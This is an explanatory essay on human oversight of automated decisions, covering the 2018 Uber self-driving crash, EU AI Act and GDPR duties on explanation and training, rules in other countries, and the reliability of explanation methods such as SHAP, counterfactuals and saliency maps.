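On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign blame.

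The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her past positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent and delayed braking for a second, partly to let the operator take over. But it did not alert the operator, Connecticut Public (2018) reported from the investigators' preliminary findings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

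The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

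Uber had trained her in a course that lasted at least three weeks and covered the system's limitations. Trainees drove on a closed track where motorised dummies simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and had to pass written and driving tests. After her training, she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The company had never reprimanded her and had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

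Uber's supervision was much weaker than its training. The division had no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017, it cut the operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars, and had the remaining operator log unusual events as well. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company checked infrequently but still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

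The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Automation complacency is a decline in monitoring that typically develops when a system rarely fails, and the NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of it. This seems a little generous to her, because complacency explains a lapse in attention better than a decision to put on a television show, and the NTSB also called her distraction deliberate.

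The operator could have braked, knew that pedestrians might cross there and chose to look away. She therefore had more control than the people Elish's term "moral crumple zone" best describes, and it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber's managers could also have reduced the risk by watching the videos or keeping the second operator, and they already knew that operators were using their phones.

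The operator faced much heavier consequences than Uber. Elish reports that soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, while not ruling out charges against the operator. Uber suspended her, then laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation that May. In 2019, prosecutors concluded that they had no basis for charging the company. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test self-driving cars in the state, and the company kept its test cars off public roads everywhere for nine months.

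### Do oversight rules excuse the people who choose the system?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that lawmakers have built this unequal treatment into policy. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that nearly all the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were, and American judges often overrode risk scores in ways that increased detention and racial disparities.

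Green doubts that training can fully solve this problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. He cites research in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it. (A later section examines the trials of training.)

Green also argues that oversight rules let agencies and vendors take credit for a system's successes and blame its operators for its failures. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible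 because they chose to use such a system. He thinks blame would shift to operators even if they were good at catching errors, because the rules would still draw attention away from those who made that choice.

He proposes instead that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval.

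Defenders of oversight reply that many of the failures come from giving the job to people without preparing or equipping them. Gaube and colleagues want overseers to have training, enough time and resources, and clear responsibilities, and warn against making people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. Green himself cites some evidence that overseers can succeed. In an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

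Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that proper oversight might have prevented some of the harm caused by Robodebt, the income-averaging algorithm in Vredenburgh's Australian example. That depends on what the overseers could have done. Someone with the authority to suspend the programme could have stopped the false debts, but staff who could only check the arithmetic would have approved them, because the fault lay in the averaging rule.

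This also shows a limit to Green's critique. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement on a specific prediction or decision, so his evidence is mostly about operators and much less about supervisors, who can withdraw a faulty system. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof, since Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the agency had shown that its overseers could oversee it properly.

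### Can training shift the blame downwards?

Training can make an operator easier to blame even when it has done little to help them. It is fair to expect more of a radiologist if training has taught them enough to catch an error and they have the time and authority to act on that knowledge. But a hospital might show a tribunal a certificate proving that the radiologist had learned about post-surgery scans, without mentioning that the workload left less than a minute for each one. This would distract the tribunal from how little control the radiologist had.

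After the crash, Uber made some changes that mainly documented operators' duties and others that made those duties easier to perform. The phone ban had been part of a larger policy booklet, but now each operator had to sign it separately. A signature makes it easier to discipline an operator who breaks the rule, but probably does little to keep them alert on a dull night drive. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the person driving looks away for several seconds. These changes are more likely than a signature to prevent a crash, although the cameras also produce evidence against the operator.

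Training records can also be evidence against an employer. Uber taught its operators to watch for jaywalkers while testing software that could not anticipate them, so it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The NTSB cited the training when it argued that Uber should have planned for this risk. Training can also help operators recognise an unsafe arrangement and object to it before anyone is hurt. Leaving operators untrained to spare them blame would make pedestrians and patients less safe.

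A tribunal could reduce the unfairness by comparing the operator with an ordinary trained person on the same shift, with the same tools and workload. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds describes what an attentive operator could have done, not how many operators would still have been attentive after dozens of uneventful trips. Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, which suggests that its managers should have asked how many would stay attentive.

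## What explanation and training does the law require?

A tribunal judging a radiologist, or the hospital that employs them, needs a standard. In the European Union, part of that standard comes from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union softened one of the Act's duties and postponed many others in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The law firm Cooley notes that this regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

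Most of the Act's rules on explanation and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that generally make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Annex I lists existing product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Annex III, and the head-scan tool is almost certainly high-risk under Annex I. Which annex applies affects when the rules start and what an affected person can demand.

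### The duty to support AI literacy

The Act's duty to train staff is much broader, because it covers every provider and deployer of any AI system, however low the risk. It has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 4 originally required these organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate systems on their behalf. They must now take measures to "support the development of" AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

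Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in marked-up text that the rest of the duty remains. Organisations still have to consider what their staff already know, the context in which they will use the system and the people they will use it on, so a hospital could not reasonably give its radiologists and its payroll staff the same course.

The legal definition of AI literacy also stayed the same. It covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to deploy AI in an informed way, and to become aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. Although the definition mentions affected persons, Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them, so the hospital has to support its radiologists' literacy but not its patients'. The definition is about general understanding, so a radiologist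 could meet it and still be bad at spotting bleeds the tool missed.

Legislators explained the change in recital 8 of the preamble. Companies and other interested parties had told them that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of provider and deployer. The legislators also cited data showing that the duty created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller businesses, although the recital contains no figures. They added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and penalties, which may be true but does little to justify weakening the duty.

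The new wording is a compromise. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing the duty from companies and instead requiring the Commission and member states to encourage training. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, objected in a joint opinion in January 2026. They wanted providers and deployers to keep the duty, with any new role for public authorities added to it. Legislators kept a weaker duty and gave public authorities a supporting role. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of member states' representatives must recommend common objectives.

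The change in the law is easy to exaggerate, because the old duty already required effort, not results. A company did not necessarily break it if an employee misunderstood a system. But the word "sufficient" in the old wording gave an inspector grounds to ask what the staff needed to know and whether they knew it. Under the new wording, a hospital that offers a sensible course could probably comply without checking whether its radiologists learned anything. This seems proportionate for a small firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters. It would be a poor standard for the hospital on its own, but the Act has a stricter rule for people who oversee high-risk systems.

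### What providers must disclose and build

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear instructions. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For the head-scan tool, the instructions would have to mention patients who move, earlier surgery and unfamiliar scanners. Where appropriate, instructions must also describe how well a system works for particular groups of people.

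The provider does not have to explain every output. The instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". So a provider whose tool shows only a probability could probably comply, as long as the hospital has enough information to interpret it properly. Article 13 also does not require an interpretable model, and is closer to the view that tested reliability is enough.

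However, Article 13 concerns what the hospital receives, and the hospital might not pass it on. The warning about surgery could stay in a manual in the purchasing department without the radiologist ever hearing of it. Whether it reaches the radiologist depends on the hospital's own training and procedures.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to put in place, and these must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

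- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

On automation bias, Article 14 mentions only awareness, which may not be enough for people to resist the bias. A provider might display a warning about over-reliance beside every scan, and the radiologist might read it, agree with it and follow the tool anyway. The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is more demanding, because oversight that never catches anything is hard to call effective. But the article sets no minimum rate of error detection, so a regulator would have to decide what rate is enough.

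The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick out a person in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The errors in the London and Detroit cases that Green describes occurred in police work, where the waiver could remove the second check.

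### Who may oversee a high-risk system

Article 26(2) is the Act's clearest requirement for trained overseers. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 4 only requires a hospital to help its staff learn, but Article 26(2) prohibits it from assigning oversight to someone who lacks the necessary training, even if it has offered them a course.

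Because the article also requires authority, it addresses both epistemic access and causal power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. It does not mention attention or motivation, though "support" could reasonably include enough staff and enough time per scan. It does not define what is necessary in any of these respects. (Official guidance on the content of training comes up in a later section.)

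The 2026 amendment postponed this duty without changing it. Until the duty takes effect, the AI Act's only general training requirement for the radiologist's employer is the weaker duty in Article 4, although medical and employment law may require more.

### When the duties apply

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The amended dates are:

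| AI Act provision | Annex III systems, such as recruitment software | Annex I systems, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 (AI literacy) | Since 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 | Same |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26(2) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 (explanation to affected persons) | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably little practical effect before 2 December 2027 | No right unless Annex III also lists the use |

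Even after these dates, many older systems will be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly on or after the relevant date. Recital 39 extends this exemption to new copies of the same type and model. A private hospital could therefore buy a head-scan tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the high-risk rules would not apply to it unless its design had changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Most software is updated often, so a lot will depend on which updates regulators consider significant.

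Legislators also allowed exceptions where product law already offers equivalent protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited for products such as medical devices. It could limit the provider's duties under Articles 13 and 14, but not the deployer's duty under Article 26 to assign trained overseers, because that article is outside the range it may limit.

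Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus as a whole "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Her criticism fits Articles 14 and 26(2) quite well, since legislators delayed them without changing their content, but it fits Article 4 less well, because they relaxed the duty itself. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises providers and deployers to keep preparing for the high-risk rules despite the delay.

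### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 gives some affected people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer makes a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

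An employer that rejected an applicant might have to explain, for example, that the software ranked her in the bottom tenth, that a recruiter looked only at the top half and that the ranking relied mainly on years of experience. This explains the decision and the system's part in it, much as Buijsman recommends, and does not necessarily require anyone to interpret the model. But if the ranking largely determined the outcome, the employer could hardly describe the main elements of the decision without some idea of what the ranking relied on. A deployer that has to answer such requests therefore needs to get that information from the provider.

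People need to know that a system was involved before they can ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Legislators postponed that duty to December 2027 along with the other high-risk rules.

Article 86 still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. A rejected applicant might therefore argue that she already has the right to an explanation. The employer could reply that the right concerns only high-risk systems, and that Article 6(2), which makes recruitment software high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also helps the employer, because every system in use today went on the market before that date.

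The employer's reading seems stronger, although a court would have to settle the question. Under that reading, people would gain the right slowly even after December 2027, because someone rejected by an older, unchanged system might still have no claim under Article 86.

The head-scan patient, by contrast, would generally have no right to an explanation under the Act, even once all its rules apply, because the tool is high-risk under Annex I and Article 86 covers only Annex III. Annex III does list systems for the triage of emergency patients, and a lawyer could argue that a tool that moves urgent scans up the worklist is one of these. That argument would be harder to make about the probability score that the radiologist relied on.

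### Meaningful explanations under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right that does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. If an organisation makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it is one.

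The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told CK little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to make Dun & Bradstreet say more, so CK went back to court.

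The Vienna court then asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the result.

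The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the court ruled out both a bare formula and a detailed account of every step. It also held that the complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the national court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a technique that the next section examines.

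The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful as well as understandable. A company would not satisfy the ruling if it sent customers a plausible story about income and payment history when its opaque model had in fact based their scores on their postcodes. But CK could not easily detect such a mismatch herself. Someone with mathematical training could have used the expert's list to recalculate her score, whereas the explanation the Court requires is easier to understand but harder to check. The Houston teachers, who suspected errors in their scores, would probably have found the expert's list more useful.

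The Court's treatment of trade secrets is a partial remedy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, notes that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An authority that has seen the formula can also compare it with what the company told the customer, but only if someone brings the dispute to it.

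The ruling's main limitation is that it covers only automated decisions, which organisations can avoid by involving a person. If a loan officer seriously considers each application and uses the score as one factor among several, the decision is not solely automated. But token human involvement may not be enough to escape the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whom to accept.

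Under the GDPR, the affected person's claim to an explanation therefore weakens as the human overseer exercises more real judgement. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output, but it may not help anyone for some time. The head-scan patient usually falls outside both laws, because a radiologist makes the diagnosis and Article 86 does not normally cover medical devices. The patient would have to rely on national medical law to find out what happened.

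### Rules outside the EU

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), issued by the CFPB, the federal agency that regulates consumer finance, states that lenders using AI may not pick their reasons from a standard checklist if those reasons fail to identify specifically and accurately why the lender refused the applicant.

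The CFPB withdrew a number of rules and guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. Rejected applicants who suspect discrimination will therefore find it harder to rely on statistics about outcomes, and the reasons in their notices may become more important.

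US federal agencies follow separate rules for their own use of AI. The White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it gave agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards. Agencies must make sure operators have enough training to interpret and act on the output. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people access to human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gives those people no general right to an explanation, which could make it hard for them to know what to argue in an appeal.

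Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, amended in June 2025, requires more of federal departments on both explanation and training. Departments rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale. They must give people a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached a decision. A general explanation of common results can be enough for the lowest-impact systems, but a refusal involving a higher-impact system needs its own explanation. Training requirements also rise with the impact level, from documentation about the system to recurring courses at the highest level. There, departments must also have a way to verify that staff have completed the courses, though this doesn't test whether staff can catch an error.

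South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Businesses that provide high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, its results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the data used to develop the AI. The Korean duty is less strict for businesses whose models nobody can explain than the Court of Justice's ruling, which accepted no excuse based on complexity. The Act also requires that people manage and supervise high-impact AI, but does not itself specify how much training they need.

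| Law or policy | Who must explain | What they must explain, and to whom | Who must have training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 4, 13 and 26(2) | Provider | Accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the output, to the deployer | Overseers of high-risk systems; for other staff, measures that support AI literacy |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, to the affected person | – |
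| EU GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation responsible for the automated decision | Which personal data it used and how, to the affected person | – |
| US credit rules | Lender | Specific principal reasons for refusal, to the applicant | – |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No general duty | Human review and appeal instead, where appropriate | People who operate high-impact AI |
| Canada's directive | Federal department | How and why it reached the decision, to the affected person | Staff who review and oversee the system, depending on its impact level |
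| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Business that provides high-impact AI | Results and main criteria, as far as feasible, to users and affected persons | No specific requirement, but people must supervise the system |

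## Which explanations help an operator judge a single output?

Most of these laws let the organisation that has to give an explanation choose its form. The choice matters to operators, who need to know whether the output in front of them is wrong. Most explanation techniques describe how a model arrived at an output, and the operator has to compare that description with what they know about the case.

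Consider a made-up lender whose model gives every loan applicant a score. A typical applicant scores 60, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 45. Low income alone brings the score down to 50, a missed payment alone brings it down to 40, and the two together bring it down to 20. One applicant has both, and a loan officer must decide whether to let the refusal stand. The officer could receive several kinds of explanation:

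| Form of explanation | Question it answers | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each factor contribute to the score? | Income −15, missed payment −25 |
| Image heat map | Which parts of an image influenced the output? | The salary line on a scanned payslip |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision? | Having no missed payment |
| Similar past cases | What happened with people like this? | 7 of 20 similar borrowers defaulted |
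| Confidence score | How likely is the predicted outcome? | 35% chance of default |
| Evidence for and against | What supports each possible decision? | A missed payment for refusal, ten years in one job for approval |
| Readable model | How does the model calculate any score? | 60 − 10 − 20 − 10 = 20 |

### How much each factor contributed

A feature attribution gives each input factor, or feature, a share of the score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular attribution method. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

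To calculate the Shapley values, start with the typical applicant's score, switch one factor at a time to this applicant's actual value, and note how far the score moves. The order affects the result, so the method takes the average over every possible order:

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 to 50 = −10 | 50 to 20 = −30 |
| Missed payment first | 40 to 20 = −20 | 60 to 40 = −20 |
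| Average (Shapley value) | −15 | −25 |

The shares add up to the 40 points that separate this applicant from a typical one. Separately, the two factors would take off only 30 points in total, so their combination takes off another 10, which the method splits equally between them.

Shapley values divide the score fairly in the sense that they meet three conditions. The shares account for the whole score, a missing factor gets no share, and a factor's share does not shrink if the model changes in a way that makes the factor matter more. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other method that adds up one share per factor meets all three. Twenty factors can be ordered in over two quintillion ways, so in practice software estimates the average from a sample of orders.

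Another common method, LIME, creates many altered versions of the case, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the real case. The weighted sum is much like the simpler stand-in rule that Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggested checking case by case.

The −15 for income means that this applicant's income lowered the score compared with a typical income, but a small pay rise might not raise the score at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP can be no better than random guessing at questions like whether a pay rise would help, unless the user can make strong further assumptions. This is because Shapley values depend on a comparison with a reference that may be far from the actual case, and models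 with identical Shapley values can behave quite differently between those two points.

The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found such failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest changing the input and rerunning the model, many times if necessary. A lender could give its loan officers a form in which they can edit a figure and see the new score.

### What would have changed the decision

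A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define it as a set of factors that is enough to change the decision, with no unnecessary factors. Their procedure switches factors to chosen alternative values, such as the average, starting with the factors that affect the score most. It continues until the decision changes, then drops any factors that weren't needed.

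Clearing this applicant's missed payment would raise the score from 20 to 50, and the lender would approve the loan. Raising their income to a typical level would bring the score only to 40, and the lender would still refuse. The counterfactual explanation is therefore the missed payment alone, although the Shapley values attribute 15 of the lost points to income. Both explanations are correct. The Shapley values divide up the score, while the counterfactual is about the decision, which also depends on the cutoff. If the lender moved the cutoff, the Shapley values would stay the same and the counterfactual would change:

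| Score needed for approval | Shapley values (income, missed payment) | Smallest change that leads to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | −15, −25 | Either factor alone |
| 45 | −15, −25 | Clearing the missed payment |
| 55 | −15, −25 | Both factors together |

Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a more extreme case with three factors. The factor with the largest Shapley value (10, compared with 6 for each of the others) cannot affect the decision, because it adds to the score only when at least one of the other two is present, and either of those alone is enough to reach the cutoff.

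For a loan officer reviewing one refusal, the counterfactual explanation is probably more useful because it shows which input to check. If the missed payment belongs to another customer, the refusal was a mistake. If the income figure is too low, correcting it to a typical level would not change the decision. But neither explanation shows whether the model should penalise missed payments so heavily.

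A counterfactual also depends on which alternatives the software tried. If the lender's model gave extra points for high incomes, the applicant might have been approved despite the missed payment with an income well above average, but the officer would not know this if the software had tested only an average income.

When several changes would each flip a decision, the organisation explaining it can pick a convenient one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical lender that refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest factors, so by its own standard it should have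 given her the explanation about her sex.

Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the lender's procedure would struggle to detect a cherry-picked counterfactual, because valid counterfactuals for the same case vary so much. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on auditors to catch cherry-picking afterwards. The EU ruling on credit scores leaves some room for cherry-picking, because courts may accept counterfactuals, but the lender's duty to explain which personal data it used should reveal that it used gender.

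### Why methods disagree about the same output

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations when they use several attribution methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often encountered this. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

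Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more about German loan applications, described by 20 factors, than about criminal defendants, described by seven. They also tended to disagree at least as much about a neural network as about a simpler model. When the researchers asked practitioners how they would choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers were either arbitrary rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions that they did not know.

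Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different methods make different comparisons. Even with only two factors, the made-up applicant's refusal has several correct attributions:

| Comparison | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a typical applicant | −15 | −25 |
| Changing one factor at a time, starting from this applicant | −20 | −30 |
| Shapley values, compared with a low earner who has never missed a payment | 0 | −30 |

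Income has no share in the third row because both people have the same income. An officer who saw only that row might tell the applicant that income played no part, which would be wrong if the applicant wanted to know how they differed from most people.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices like these. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which researchers should report along with the result. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that methods can disagree even about a model that just sums its factors, if those factors tend to occur together. For example, one method might replace an applicant's income while ignoring their payment history, while another accounts for the fact that people with low incomes miss more payments. A provider could spare loan officers much of this confusion by stating next to the chart whom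 the method compares the applicant with.

### Heat maps and the scrambled model

For images, the usual form of attribution is a heat map. The simplest shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others modify that calculation or use larger regions from a late stage of the network. If the lender's software reads salaries from scanned payslips, the map might highlight the salary line. This would show the officer which part of the page mattered, but not that the software had misread €2,900 as €2,000.

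A heat map can also look right without having much to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned settings with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should change the map. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM barely changed even when the whole network was random.

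In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images so that the network could only memorise them. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of each image. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture regardless of what it shows. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it follows the anatomy, even if it has little to do with the diagnosis.

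Later work made the scrambling test look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that most of the test images contained a single centred object, which a map might highlight even for a random network. They designed tasks where they knew what a correct map should show. In one, each image contained a digit and a shape, but only one of the two determined the answer. On these tasks, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from those for a random network.

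Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random noise does very well on the scrambling test because it looks nothing like the map it replaces. They also showed that scrambling only the later layers leaves much of the network's earlier processing intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

Binder and colleagues compared the scrambling test's results with those of an occlusion test, which blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how far the output changes. Guided Backprop clearly outperformed plain gradients on the occlusion test but ranked below them on the scrambling test. The occlusion test is also imperfect, because a partly blurred image may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A provider that reports only one of these tests therefore gives a hospital fairly weak evidence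 that its heat maps are faithful.

An equivalent of the occlusion test is easier to run on a loan application. If removing a missed payment raises the applicant's score by 30 points and replacing a low income with a typical one raises it by 20, an explanation that ranked income as the more important factor would fail the test.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

Some misleading explanations are deliberate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that someone who controls a model can make both methods give innocent-looking explanations for decisions that depend entirely on race or gender.

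*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that such deception remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and does not inspect the model directly. There has been some progress on detecting it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests AXE, a measure of explanation quality, against a repeat of the 2019 attack. AXE consistently scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones, but someone who knew about the measure might design an attack to get round it.

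A loan officer has no practical way to detect manipulation from the explanation alone. The lender would have to inspect the model, or have someone independent inspect it, before officers rely on its explanations.

### Past cases, confidence and evidence

Software can show the officer what happened in similar cases instead of explaining the model's calculation. It measures how far apart applicants are on their recorded factors and retrieves the closest ones. If 7 of the 20 most similar borrowers defaulted, the officer can open their files and judge whether they really resemble this applicant.

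Which 20 people the software retrieves depends heavily on how it measures similarity, such as whether it gives income more weight than payment history. The lender knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so the sample leaves out everyone it refused. Borrowers approved despite a missed payment may have had unusual strengths that this applicant lacks. Unless the model itself works by comparing cases, the examples do not show why it gave this score.

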